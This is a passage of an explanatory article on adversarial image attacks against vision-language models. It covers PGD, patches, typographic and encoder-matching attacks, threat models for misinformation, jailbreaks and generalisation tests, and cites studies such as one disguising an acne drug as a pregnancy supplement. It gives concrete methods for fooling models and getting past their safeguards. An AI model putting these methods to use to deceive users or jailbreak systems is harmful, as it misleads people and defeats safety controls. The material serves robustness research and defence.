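# Threat models for attacks on vision-language models: misinformation, generalisation tests and jailbreaks

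## What is a vision-language model, and how can an image be used to attack one?

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. For example, a user might photograph a street sign, a receipt or a skin rash and ask a question about it. OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemma 3 are all VLMs. An attacker who controls the image can often spoil the model's answer, and sometimes choose it. Researchers build such attacks for different reasons. They may want to mislead an honest user, find out where a model starts to fail on unfamiliar images, or get it to write harmful text that it would normally refuse to write.

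### From image to answer

Most VLMs consist of a vision encoder, a connector and a language model, and an image passes through them in that order. The vision encoder turns the image $I$ into a list of vectors, $V = E_v(I)$. The connector $f$ converts these into the kind of vectors the language model uses for words, $Z^v = f(V)$. The language model receives them together with the vectors $Z^t$ of the user's question and writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In the notation of *Vision Inference Former* (2026), the model assigns a probability $p(o_l \mid o_{<l}, Z)$ to every possible next token $o_l$ at each step, given the tokens already written, $o_{<l}$, and the combined input $Z = [Z^v, Z^t]$.

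*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the sizes for Gemma 3, a family of open models. The model takes an image of 896 × 896 pixels. Its encoder, a network called SigLIP with about 417 million parameters, cuts the image into squares of 14 × 14 pixels and produces one vector for each of the 4,096 squares. Averaging the vectors of neighbouring squares reduces them to 256, and a linear projection then gives each vector the length that the language model expects. The language model therefore receives the image as 256 extra tokens in the prompt. *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes the usual arrangement as a single stream of tokens, some of which come from an image. Nothing in that architecture marks the image's tokens as less trustworthy than the user's words.

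Developers rarely train the encoder from scratch. The best-known family of pretrained encoders is CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021. CLIP pairs an image encoder with a text encoder and learns from captioned images to place each image's vector close to its caption's vector. SigLIP learns in a similar way. Some papers call CLIP itself a VLM, and use "large vision-language model" or "multimodal large language model" for models that answer in text. In *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the Qwen team started from a published SigLIP-2 encoder and added a small two-layer network as the connector, to merge each 2 × 2 block of visual vectors into one token. They trained only the connector at first, on about 67 billion tokens, and then all three parts together.

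An attacker can therefore download the same encoder that the target uses, or a closely related one. Some developers also keep the encoder frozen throughout training and train only the connector and the language model. Ye, Rong and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* that this leaves the encoder without robust defences of its own.

A minority of models have no separate encoder and feed patches of the image straight into the language model. *From Pixels to Words* (2026) names Fuyu and EVE as early examples. Chen, Ni and colleagues trained both designs at matched sizes in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026). The encoder-free models needed more computation to do equally well on images, but the fitted curves predict that they catch up at around $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations, roughly a thousandth of what a recent flagship model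 uses in pretraining. If the design spreads, attackers will no longer have a public encoder as a convenient stand-in for part of the target, but they will still be able to attack the model by altering an image's pixels.

### Projected gradient descent

An adversarial example is an input deliberately designed to make a model fail, so a blurry photo that a model happens to get wrong does not count. Usually the attacker must also keep the altered image close to the original, within a limit called the perturbation budget, written ε. Under the most common rule, the $\ell_\infty$ norm, no pixel value may change by more than ε. Other norms limit the overall size of the change ($\ell_2$) or the number of values changed ($\ell_0$).

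The standard way to find such an image is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put it forward as about the strongest attack open to anyone who relies on gradients alone. It goes like this:

1. Compute the gradient. Run the image through the model and measure the loss, a number that grows as the output moves away from the correct answer. Then work backwards through the network to find, for every pixel value, whether raising it slightly would raise or lower the loss.
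2. Nudge the pixels. Move every value by a small fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss. Only the sign of the gradient matters here, and its size plays no part.
3. Clip to the budget. Wherever a value has strayed more than ε from the original, bring it back to the edge of the allowed range.
4. Repeat from the new image.

In symbols, with $\theta$ for the model's weights, $y$ for the correct answer and $\Pi$ for the clipping:

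$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

$\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed changes. (The method climbs the loss, and owes the word "descent" to the equivalent description of going down the negative loss.)

Take one pixel value of 120 on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255, and a budget of ε = 8/255. The fraction is there because software commonly rescales brightness to run from 0 to 1; on the original scale the budget is 8 levels, so the value has to stay between 112 and 128. Mądry and colleagues used this budget on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with seven steps of 2 levels each. They began from a random point inside the budget. Starting from the original value instead, a run might look like this:

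| Step | Direction that raises the loss | After the nudge | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | up | 122 | 122 |
| 2 | up | 124 | 124 |
| 3 | up | 126 | 126 |
| 4 | up | 128 | 128 |
| 5 | up | 130 | 128 |
| 6 | down | 126 | 126 |
| 7 | up | 128 | 128 |

The direction can flip, as in step 6, because the other pixels have changed and the gradient has changed with them. Shifting one pixel value by 8 levels has almost no effect. But an 896 × 896 colour image has about 2.4 million of these values, and the attack shifts them all at once, each in the direction that helps the attack.

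Repeating the gradient step makes the attack stronger. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR10 network specifically to resist PGD, and it classified 87.3% of untouched test images correctly. Accuracy fell to 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method, an older attack that uses the whole budget in a single step, to 50.0% under seven PGD steps, and to 45.8% under twenty. In a separate experiment, they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They take this as evidence that a gradient-based attacker would not do much better by other means, though they leave open that rare images with much higher losses exist.

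An attack is a meaningful test only if its budget, the most the attacker may change each pixel, is small enough. Mądry and colleagues point out that with a budget above half the brightness scale, an attacker can turn any picture into a uniform grey, which no classifier can identify correctly.

To turn PGD on a VLM, the attacker mainly has to change the loss. Suppose the aim is to make the model answer with a particular sentence $o_1, \ldots, o_n$. The loss is then the improbability of that sentence given the image and the question,

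$$L = -\sum_{l=1}^{n} \log p(o_l \mid o_{<l}, Z),$$

and the attacker steps in the direction that lowers it. The gradient runs back through the language model, the connector and the encoder to the pixels. Text offers no such slope to follow, since one can swap a word for another but cannot make it 3% different. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the terminology that the US standards institute NIST maintains for this field, count it as an advantage of images for attackers that gradient methods apply to them directly.

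### Patches and written words

Many attackers have no need to hide. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, dropped the limit on how far a pixel may change and instead confined the change to one region of the image, a sticker. They optimised the sticker $p$ for its average effect over many photographs $x$, locations $l$ and transformations $t$ such as rotation and scaling:

$$\widehat{p} = \arg\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\left[\log \Pr\left(\widehat{y} \mid A(p, x, l, t)\right)\right]$$

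Here $A$ pastes the sticker into the photograph and $\widehat{y}$ is the label the attacker wants. Because of the averaging, the attacker does not need to know the scene in advance. In Brown and colleagues' best-known demonstration, an image classifier labelled a photo of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With the printed sticker lying on the table, the label changed to "toaster", with 99% confidence. A picture of a real toaster worked much less well. Brown and colleagues observe that many systems run without anyone checking each input, and that a person who did notice the sticker might take it for art. They attacked plain classifiers, but Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, describe later patches that work on several VLMs and across tasks.

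Typographic attacks use written words to fool a model, and they need no optimisation. In an example reported by The Decoder, OpenAI's researchers found that their own model, CLIP, classified an apple as an iPod when it had a handwritten note with the word "iPod" on it. In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) measured how well these attacks work, using 1,162 photographs of everyday objects, each with an unrelated word on a sticky note beside it. For comparison, they made a copy of every photograph with the writing painted over. They asked VLMs to choose between two labels, the object and the word on the note, such as "clock" and "taxi".

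| Model | Correct, writing painted over | Correct, writing visible |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6 13B | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA 1.6 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the test favours the attacker because it offers the wrong word as one of only two possible answers. Even so, guessing would score 50%, and the CLIP encoder used by both LLaVA models in the table scored 33.9% when tested on its own, so the writing pulled it towards the wrong label. The LLaVA model with the larger language model recovered most of the loss, which suggests that a capable language model can partly make up for an encoder that is easily misled by text. A note that says "taxi" only mislabels an object, but text in an image can also give the model instructions, which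 makes it a prompt injection.

### What the attacker knows

PGD as described above requires white-box access, meaning that the attacker has the model's weights, which are needed to compute the gradient. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, like any customer of a commercial chatbot. Access between these two levels is usually called grey-box. For example, an attacker may know which public encoder a product uses but nothing about its language model. Of 65 studies that Jain and colleagues tabulated, 36 assumed black-box access, 16 white-box and 4 grey-box, while 9 mixed several levels.

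A black-box attacker can estimate the gradient by sending the model many slightly different images and comparing the replies. Or the attacker can build the attack on a surrogate model, an open model whose weights they have, and then try the finished image on the real target. If it works there too, the attack transfers. Transfer rates vary widely between kinds of attack.

A universal attack, such as the toaster sticker, is one image or perturbation that works across many prompts or inputs, so the attacker can make it once and pass it on. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong output, such as calling a cat anything but a cat. A targeted attack needs one particular wrong output, which is generally harder to get. For example, the model might have to call the cat a fire engine.

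### Threat models

These choices make up a threat model, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. In a complete threat model for a VLM, the attacker might want the model to describe a stop sign as a speed-limit sign (goal), have the weights of the vision encoder but not of the language model (knowledge), and be able to change each pixel value of one photograph by up to 8/255 without knowing what the user will ask (capabilities).

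They insist on a threat model because a claim of robustness is otherwise hard to test. If a company announces that its VLM is robust to image attacks and a critic produces an image that fools it, the company can always object, for example that the critic changed the pixels too much or used weights that no real attacker would have. No experiment could then prove the company wrong. If the claim instead covers any change to the image, the uniform grey image refutes it. Carlini and colleagues write that defences proposed without a threat model are often either unfalsifiable or trivially falsifiable.

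Suppose the company claims that an attacker with full access to the weights, limited to changing each pixel value by 8/255, cannot push accuracy on a given test set below 60%. A single PGD run that did so within that limit would disprove the claim. A critic who needs 16/255 to do it has learned something useful about the model but has not broken the defence, because the claim only covers changes up to 8/255. A defence that truly holds against an attacker with the weights also holds against one without them, but a defence tested only against black-box attackers may fail once the weights leak.

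## How do the threat models for misinformation, generalisation tests and jailbreaks differ?

In a misinformation attack, the attacker uses the model to deceive an honest user. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get harmful output that the model was trained to refuse. A generalisation test needs no attacker, because it checks whether a model still answers correctly on inputs unlike its training data.

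| | Misinformation | Generalisation test | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | A third party who supplies the image, for example by posting it online | A researcher | The user |
| Who is harmed | The user who believes the answer, or a person it slanders | Nobody during the test, but later users may meet the same failure | Whoever the user turns the output against |
| Who controls the image | The attacker | The researcher | The user |
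| Who controls the prompt | Usually the honest user, sometimes the attacker | The researcher | The user |
| What must stay hidden | The alteration, from the honest user | Nothing | Nothing from any person, though the attack must get past the model's safeguards |
| What counts as success | The model gives the false answer the attacker wants, and the image looks ordinary | The model answers correctly | The model produces the harmful output |

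### One medicine box under each threat model

In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) altered a photograph of a box of Roaccutane, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. The change moved the photograph's vector, as computed by public CLIP encoders, closer to that of Natalben, a supplement for pregnant women. A person still sees Roaccutane, but when the researchers asked ChatGPT whether they could take it while pregnant, it answered that this was generally safe. Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen 3.6 Plus, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 each called the drug safe all five times. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised it and gave a warning.

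This is a misrecognition attack, which makes a model perceive something other than what a person sees in the image. The answer would have been fine for Natalben. Zhang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the response serves the attacker's aim and a person viewing the image notices nothing wrong. For the medicine box, they allowed changes of up to 32/255 per pixel value, four times their usual limit, because images with prominent text are harder to disguise. They presume this is because the models read the name on the box.

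A researcher testing generalisation might photograph the same box crushed, half in shadow or in fog, or draw it in a few lines, and then ask the model which drug it is. A wrong answer could hurt a pregnant user as badly as one caused by the attacker. But nobody has chosen the error, and it will occur only as often as such images do.

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user. Suppose he photographs a medicine box, asks how to give someone a harmful dose without their noticing, and adds a pattern to the photograph that makes the model comply. The pattern can be visible, since he put it there himself. He also wants the model to read the box correctly, because instructions for the wrong drug would be useless. In *When Data Manipulation Meets Attack Goals*, Dai, Ma and colleagues (2025) use this difference to distinguish jailbreaks from what they call camouflage attacks. A camouflage attack produces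 a wrong answer, whereas a jailbreak typically produces an answer that fits the request and that safeguards would normally block.

### Honest and malicious users

An attacker needs to hide changes to an image only if someone else will look at it. Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, therefore distinguish malicious users from honest users harmed by a third party's content. They studied attacks on honest users and found that changes as small as 1/255 were enough to make a model write captions the researchers had chosen. Jailbreak studies of the same period allowed changes of 16/255 or more, and some set no limit. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) make the same distinction in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, writing that a malicious user has no need for stealth, while a malicious third party may face stricter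 constraints.

An image that looks like television static can work as a jailbreak and still be useless for deceiving anyone on social media. A success rate from a study that sets no limit on changes to the image is therefore weak evidence of the danger to honest users. A success rate from a study that allows only small changes is better evidence of what a malicious user could do, since that user can make small changes too.

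The threat also depends on who writes the prompt. Zhang and colleagues imagine an ideal attacker who can make the model see any picture while the user sees a different one. Even this attacker could not get an assistant with access to current news to reply "Elon Musk" when a user asks who died today, because no picture makes that an honest answer. An attacker who also writes the question can get that reply. He posts an image of a headline about the death of a famous billionaire, altered so that the model sees a photograph of Musk, and asks "who is it?" The model answers "Elon Musk", and readers take this to mean that Musk has died.

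Some attacks belong under both headings. A user may alter a forbidden picture so that the model takes it for a harmless one and agrees to edit it. The user needs to hide the forbidden content from the model, rather than hide the alteration from people, who should still recognise what the picture shows. Zhang and colleagues don't regard this as a jailbreak, because the model applies its rules to what it perceives. Judged by the outcome, however, it is a jailbreak, because the user obtains output that the model should have refused. Teaching the model to refuse more firmly would not help, since it already refuses such pictures when it recognises them.

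### What each kind of test measures

Let $f$ be the model, $x$ an image, $y$ the correct answer and $L$ the loss. A generalisation test estimates the average loss over some unfamiliar range of images $Q$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\left[L(f(x),y)\right]$$

For robustness against an attacker, Carlini and colleagues, in their 2019 paper on evaluation, take the worst image $x'$ within a distance ε of each original, and average over the originals $\mathcal{X}$:

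$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{X}}\left[\max_{x':\,\mathcal{D}(x,x')<\epsilon} L(f(x'),y)\right]$$

$\mathcal{D}$ measures how far apart two images are. A few hundred or thousand samples are often enough to estimate an average. Sampling will not find a maximum, so researchers search for it with attacks such as PGD. If the search fails, a worse image may still exist.

A jailbreak has no correct answer $y$ to compare the output with. Carlini and colleagues (2023) look for any input $X$ for which $\texttt{isToxic}(\texttt{Gen}(X))$ is true, where $\texttt{Gen}(X)$ is the model's output and $\texttt{isToxic}$ checks it for words on a list. They chose this definition of toxicity, which they call extremely simplistic, because a program can apply it automatically.

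Tu, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *How Many Unicorns Are in This Image?*, combined all three kinds of test in one benchmark, with a different measure for each. On unfamiliar images, they counted correct answers to questions such as how many cars there are. For misrecognition, they altered 200 photographs whose main objects two annotators had listed, and measured how often models gave descriptions unrelated to the picture. For jailbreaks through the image, they scored responses for toxicity automatically and counted those above a threshold, such as 0.5 out of 1, as toxic. They found the open models of 2023 easy to mislead about what a picture showed, but could not reliably make them write toxic text by altering the image alone, a difference that a single robustness score would have hidden.

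### Why researchers study robustness

Carlini and colleagues' 2019 paper gives three common reasons for studying adversarial robustness: to defend against a real adversary, to learn how a system behaves in the worst case, and to measure progress towards human ability.

The obvious reason to study misinformation and jailbreaks is to defend against real adversaries. These adversaries gain from false answers or forbidden instructions, so a study should give its attacker roughly the access and skills they would have.

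A worst-case study doesn't need a plausible attacker. Carlini and colleagues doubt that many people have a financial motive to crash self-driving cars, but engineers still want to know what could make one crash. Random testing is likely to miss rare failures. A system that fails on one input in a billion has a better than 99.9% chance of passing a million random tests. If a powerful attacker searches for a failure and cannot find one, that is much stronger evidence that the system will not fail by chance.

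Models match or beat people on many image benchmarks, yet small changes to an image can reduce their accuracy to the level of guessing. No person does that badly, which suggests that models recognise things differently from people. Carlini and colleagues give this comparison with human ability as a reason for adversarial tests, and it is also a good reason for generalisation tests. For example, people can recognise a cat in a few pencil lines, and a generalisation test can check whether a model can too.

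Studies can pursue the same attack goal for different reasons. The stated purpose of the 2023 jailbreak experiments by Carlini and colleagues was mainly to measure worst-case behaviour, with no particular adversary in mind, although the experiments resemble work on malicious users. White-box access is right for that purpose. The results show that harmful inputs exist, but they don't show whether a customer of a closed chatbot could find them.

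### How much freedom the attacker has

A perturbation budget is only one way to limit an attacker. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes five levels of attacker freedom, based on whether the attacker can choose the starting image and what a person must still see in the result.

| Level | What the attacker may submit | Example from Gilmer and colleagues |
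|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, with changes that no person can detect | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | A pirated boxing match, cropped to get past a copyright detector |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that a person would take for a real input | A disguise that gets a banned person past both face-recognition cameras and guards |
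| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a required content | A spam image, which must still deliver its advertisement |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

Misinformation usually sits in the middle of this scale. If the attacker needs the model to misread one famous photograph, such as a picture of the moon landing, the change must be content-preserving and must not arouse suspicion. If any picture of a medicine box will do, the attacker can pick the one that is easiest to disguise, and the result only has to be non-suspicious. Zhang and colleagues argue that imperceptibility makes the harm possible, because the user gets no sign that the model is responding to a different image. This holds for alterations that would look like tampering, but the user rarely has the original to compare, so faint grain that passes for a poor-quality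 upload would probably work just as well. Many experiments therefore use tighter perturbation budgets than the situation requires.

Most image jailbreaks are unconstrained, since the user can upload pure noise. Attackers who want to get a forbidden picture past a filter are more restricted. If any objectionable image will do, the input is content-constrained, because it must keep some objectionable content. An attacker who wants to humiliate a particular person with a particular photograph can make only content-preserving changes.

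The scale describes attackers, so it doesn't strictly apply to generalisation tests, but the researcher works under similar rules. Rotating or darkening an existing photograph is a content-preserving change, and a new sketch of a named object is a content-constrained input. Both must preserve the content, because otherwise there is no correct answer to score against. An attacker can also use the researcher's method and submit ordinary, unaltered images until the model gets one wrong.

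### Three meanings of "misinformation"

Researchers use the word "misinformation" for at least three different problems, and only one of them is misrecognition.

A model may misreport an image, for example by mistaking Roaccutane for a prenatal supplement. The user then receives false information that they have no reason to suspect.

A user may instead ask a model to write something false, such as a news story claiming that Roaccutane is safe in pregnancy. The user knows the story is false, and the victims are its readers. If the model should refuse and the user finds a way round the refusal, this is a jailbreak. Dai and colleagues' categories show how easily misinformation attacks and jailbreaks get mixed up. They class attacks that make a model output false information as camouflage, but they class as jailbreaks hateful memes, which they describe as spreading stereotypes and misinformation.

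Someone may instead give the model false text. The photograph of the Roaccutane box is genuine and unaltered, but the accompanying post calls the contents a new vitamin for pregnant women, and the model repeats the claim. Jain and colleagues report evidence that several VLMs rely heavily on text and treat the image as secondary evidence. Better image recognition would not fix this, because the model may recognise the box correctly and still follow the caption. The sticky notes that made models mislabel everyday objects are an intermediate case, because the false text is part of the picture.

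Tu and colleagues also asked hypothetical questions, such as how many cars there would be if someone added one to the scene. A model needs both the text and the image to answer these correctly, whereas with a false caption it goes wrong by believing the text.

### How a 2026 survey sorts the attacks

Jain and colleagues' survey of March 2026 sorts 65 works by the attacker's main objective.

| Objective | What the attacker wants | Works |
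|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Wrong or attacker-influenced answers, usually to harmless prompts | 20 |
| Safety | Prohibited or harmful output | 21 |
| Control | A model that follows the attacker's instructions in place of the user's | 14 |
| Training-time | Lasting bad behaviour, planted through corrupted training data or components | 11 |

One work, by Tao and colleagues, counts twice because it uses poisoned training data to plant a jailbreak, so the numbers add up to 66. Misrecognition attacks fall under integrity and jailbreaks under safety. The almost equal totals reflect what researchers have published and what the survey selected, not how often either kind of attack happens.

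The table has no row for generalisation tests because the survey leaves out studies of generalisation, bias and calibration unless they involve an adversary. It also leaves out work without peer review. The rows overlap: Jain and colleagues assign each work to its main objective, but note that altered images which corrupt a model's perception often weaken its safeguards too. Among the jailbreaks they include a method that rewrites harmful requests into forms unlike the training data, which makes the model less certain that the requests are malicious. The survey would have excluded a study that found the same weakness while testing generalisation with no attacker in mind.

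## How can an altered image make a model describe something that is not there?

Attackers alter the image using one of two objectives. With an output-matching objective, they change the pixels until the whole model is likely to write a sentence they have chosen. This gives them control over the exact words but requires the weights of the entire model. With an encoder-matching objective, they change the pixels until the vision encoder gives the image nearly the same vector as a different picture or a piece of text. The language model then describes what that vector represents. This requires only the weights of the encoder, or of a similar public one, but attackers do not control the exact words.

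### Output matching

Output matching uses the loss given earlier for forcing a chosen sentence, such as the caption "Please reset your password". With $\hat{o}_1, \ldots, \hat{o}_n$ for the tokens of that sentence, $q$ for the prompt and $\delta$ for the change to the photograph $x$, the attacker solves

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; -\sum_{l=1}^{n} \log p(\hat{o}_l \mid \hat{o}_{<l}, q, x+\delta)$$

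For an untargeted attack, the attacker replaces the chosen sentence with a correct caption and maximises the same sum. This pushes the model away from the correct caption and towards whichever other output is easiest to reach.

In 2023, Schlarmann and Hein ran both versions on OpenFlamingo, an open model with 9 billion parameters and a CLIP encoder. They had access to its weights and used the same short prompt throughout. They altered photographs from COCO, a standard collection of captioned everyday scenes, using 500 steps of APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. They counted a targeted attack as successful only if the output contained the whole target caption.

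| Target caption | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| "Please reset your password" | 51.7% | 100% |
| "A person suffers severe side effects after vaccination" | 4.0% | 83.8% |

The longer caption is harder because the model has to produce every word correctly. If each word had a 90% chance of being correct, all four words of the password message would appear 66% of the time, and all eight words of the vaccination message 43% of the time. More computation raised the success rate in a separate run on 100 images at 1/255, from 12% after 100 steps to 56% after 500 and 83% after 5,000.

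Untargeted attacks needed far less work. Schlarmann and Hein scored the resulting captions with CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches those written by people. The score fell from 84.0 to 9.6 at 1/255 and to 1.7 at 4/255. Human captions randomly assigned to the wrong photographs score about 3, so the model's captions at 4/255 were worse than random ones. In one example, the model described a herd of grazing horses as a giraffe trying to drink from a bucket.

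Later open models turned out to be just as easy to steer for an attacker with the weights. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, attacked LLaVA, Phi-3, Qwen2-VL and DeepSeek-VL. Plain PGD failed to force exact sentences from LLaVA. They blame this partly on the clipping step, which interrupts the smooth path that the gradient follows. Their Vision-language model Manipulation Attack therefore does without clipping. It writes each pixel value $x'$ as a function of a new variable $z$, where $x_{\min}$ and $x_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest values the budget allows:

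$$x' = x_{\min} + \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}\,(x_{\max} - x_{\min})$$

For example, with a budget of 8 levels, a pixel value of 120 stays at 120 when $z = 0$, rises to about 126 when $z = 2$, and never passes 128, however large $z$ becomes. The attacker can therefore adjust $z$ freely with Adam, a common optimiser that smooths each step by averaging over recent gradients. On Phi-3, the two changes together raised the success rate from 71% to 96% and cut the average number of steps from 104 to 26.

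Using five prompts, ten images and ten target sentences, Wang and colleagues made the models produce the target sentence about 90% of the time, averaged over the four models. They could also make a model answer that a visible object was absent. For 518 photographs, they asked whether an object in the picture was present. The models wrongly answered no in at most 6.7% of cases when the image was unaltered, and in at least 98.97% when the attack changed each pixel value by up to 4/255.

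The attacker's objective includes the prompt $q$, but an honest user writes their own prompt, and these success rates don't account for that difficulty. Wang and colleagues give some evidence that the attack can still work when the user words the question differently. One altered image made LLaVA answer "Vint Cerf" both when asked who invented the World Wide Web and when asked who is known as its father, although they had built the attack with only one of these questions. But this image had a perturbation budget of 16/255, and they show only a handful of such examples. They also acknowledge that the attack transfers poorly to other model architectures and gets harder as the target sentence gets longer.

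All of these attacks start afresh for each photograph. Parekh (2026), in *CaptionFool*, built a universal attack instead, a set of small squares that an attacker can paste into any photograph. The target was BLIP, an open captioning model from 2022, and Parekh had its weights. With $M$ marking the squares that may change, $c$ the target caption, $f$ the model and $\mathcal{L}$ the improbability of the caption, the objective adds up the loss over a small set of photographs $\mathcal{X}$:

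$$\min_{\delta, M} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{X}} \mathcal{L}\big(f(x + \delta \odot M),\, c\big)$$

Parekh chose the patches that the encoder attended to most across a batch of photographs, tuned their contents on 20 images, and tested them on 50 unseen images from a different collection. When the target was a harmless word such as "pillow", BLIP produced it 52% of the time with 3 of the image's 577 patches altered, 84% with 5, and 94% with 7, which is about 1.2% of the image. With 7 patches, the rate was 96% for insults and 95% for offensive slang.

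CaptionFool gives the attacker less control than these rates suggest. Each target was a single word or short term in the phrase "a picture of a ...", whereas Schlarmann and Hein targeted full sentences. One of Parekh's sample captions for the target "bottle" is "a person on a motorcycle with a bottle", so the attack may sometimes only add a false object to an otherwise reasonable description. The method also lets pixels inside the patches change far more than a budget such as 8/255 would allow, so a person could probably see the patches. Parekh did not test whether they work on any newer model.

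### Encoder matching

In encoder matching, the attacker never needs to run the language model. Zhang and colleagues used this method to disguise the acne drug as a pregnancy supplement. They started with a set $E$ of public CLIP encoders and looked for an altered image $x'$ whose vector pointed in nearly the same direction as the target's in all of them:

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \sum_{f \in E} \cos\big(f(x'),\, f(x_{\text{target}})\big), \qquad \cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

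The cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The attacker adds it up over several encoders because a change may exploit a quirk of just one. Suppose the similarity between the altered photograph and the target is 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 on three encoders. A change that lifts the first to 0.5 but lowers the others to 0.1 and 0 leaves the sum at 0.6, so the attacker gains nothing. Raising all three by 0.1 brings the sum to 0.9. The attacker hopes that a change that works on every public encoder will also work on the victim's.

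The target can also be a phrase, because CLIP gives images and their captions similar vectors. In that case, the attacker replaces $f(x_{\text{target}})$ with the text encoder's vector for the phrase.

Zhang and colleagues had the weights of the public encoders but only black-box access to the victim models, which included commercial assistants. A grey-box attacker who knows which public encoder the victim model uses can attack that encoder directly.

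The encoder usually processes the image separately from the question. An image altered to imitate a pregnancy supplement can therefore mislead the model on many different questions, and the attacker doesn't need to guess which one the user will ask. However, the model writes its own answer about the supplement, so the attacker can't control the wording, and the answer may include something the attacker wanted left out.

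#### The experiments of 2023

Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, tested targeted encoder matching on open models such as LLaVA and MiniGPT-4. They treated these models as black boxes and built the altered images on surrogates such as CLIP, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. They tried matching each image either to the target caption or to a picture generated from that caption. They measured success by using CLIP's text encoders to compute how similar the attacked model's reply was to the target caption.

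On LLaVA, transfer from the surrogates alone achieved almost nothing. The similarity was 0.388 for unaltered images and 0.400 for altered ones. Zhao and colleagues then refined the images by querying the victim. Let $s(x)$ be the similarity between the target caption and the victim's reply to image $x$. They added $N$ small random patterns $\delta_n$ to the image, one at a time, and estimated the gradient from the changes in $s$:

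$$\nabla s(x) \approx \frac{1}{N\sigma} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \big[s(x + \sigma\delta_n) - s(x)\big]\,\delta_n$$

Here $\sigma$ sets the size of the patterns. A pattern's weight is positive if it brings the reply closer to the target and negative if it moves the reply away. With queries, the similarity on LLaVA rose to 0.542, while replies to unaltered images already scored 0.388. The effect is clear, but 0.542 is an average similarity, not a success rate, so we can't tell from it how many replies a reader would have taken for a description of the target.

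A target picture seems to work somewhat better than a target phrase. Ai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs*, reran both of Zhao and colleagues' methods on three open models and two photo collections. The target picture scored higher in five of the six comparisons, for example 0.623 against 0.571 on MiniGPT-4.

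Tu and colleagues used target words in their misleading-image test. They altered each of their 200 annotated photographs until a single CLIP encoder matched it to "dog", "spaceship" and "coconut", which took about five minutes per image. They then asked each model to describe the picture, in four different wordings, and counted it as misled only if all four descriptions were unrelated to the annotated objects. These are the rates for five of the twelve open models, for the version of the attack that used all three words at once:

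| Model | Unaltered | Random noise | ε = 32/255 | ε = 64/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, first version, 7B | 19.0% | 23.5% | 81.5% | 87.5% |
| LLaVA 1.5 13B | 24.0% | 21.0% | 39.5% | 60.0% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 8.5% | 26.5% | 25.0% | 57.5% |
| CogVLM | 11.0% | 11.0% | 13.0% | 35.0% |
| Fuyu | 22.5% | 28.5% | 29.0% | 50.5% |

The first two columns of numbers matter as much as the last two. Models failed to name the annotated objects in up to a quarter of untouched photographs, so the attack does not account for all of each rate. Qwen-VL-Chat and Fuyu did about as badly under random noise as under the attack at 32/255, which suggests that the optimisation added little at this budget. The budgets are also four and eight times the 8/255 that Zhao and colleagues allowed, and an honest user might well notice such changes.

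Tu and colleagues chose target words but scored the attack as untargeted, and its effects were often untargeted too. Most of the open models described a person when shown an altered photograph of a hummingbird. Tu and colleagues tested the closed model GPT-4V on images that had already fooled all four versions of LLaVA. At a perturbation size of 64/255, GPT-4V misdescribed 30% of these images and declined to answer for another 48%.

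#### Better targets and cheaper attacks

A single target picture shows only one version of a thing. If the target is a photograph of a white ambulance seen from the side, the attack may end up imitating the angle or the background. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SGHA-Attack*, therefore generate many pictures from the target caption and keep the $K$ that CLIP rates closest to it. They then match the altered image to all of them, by minimising

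$$1 - \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \cos\big(f(x'),\, f(x_k)\big),$$

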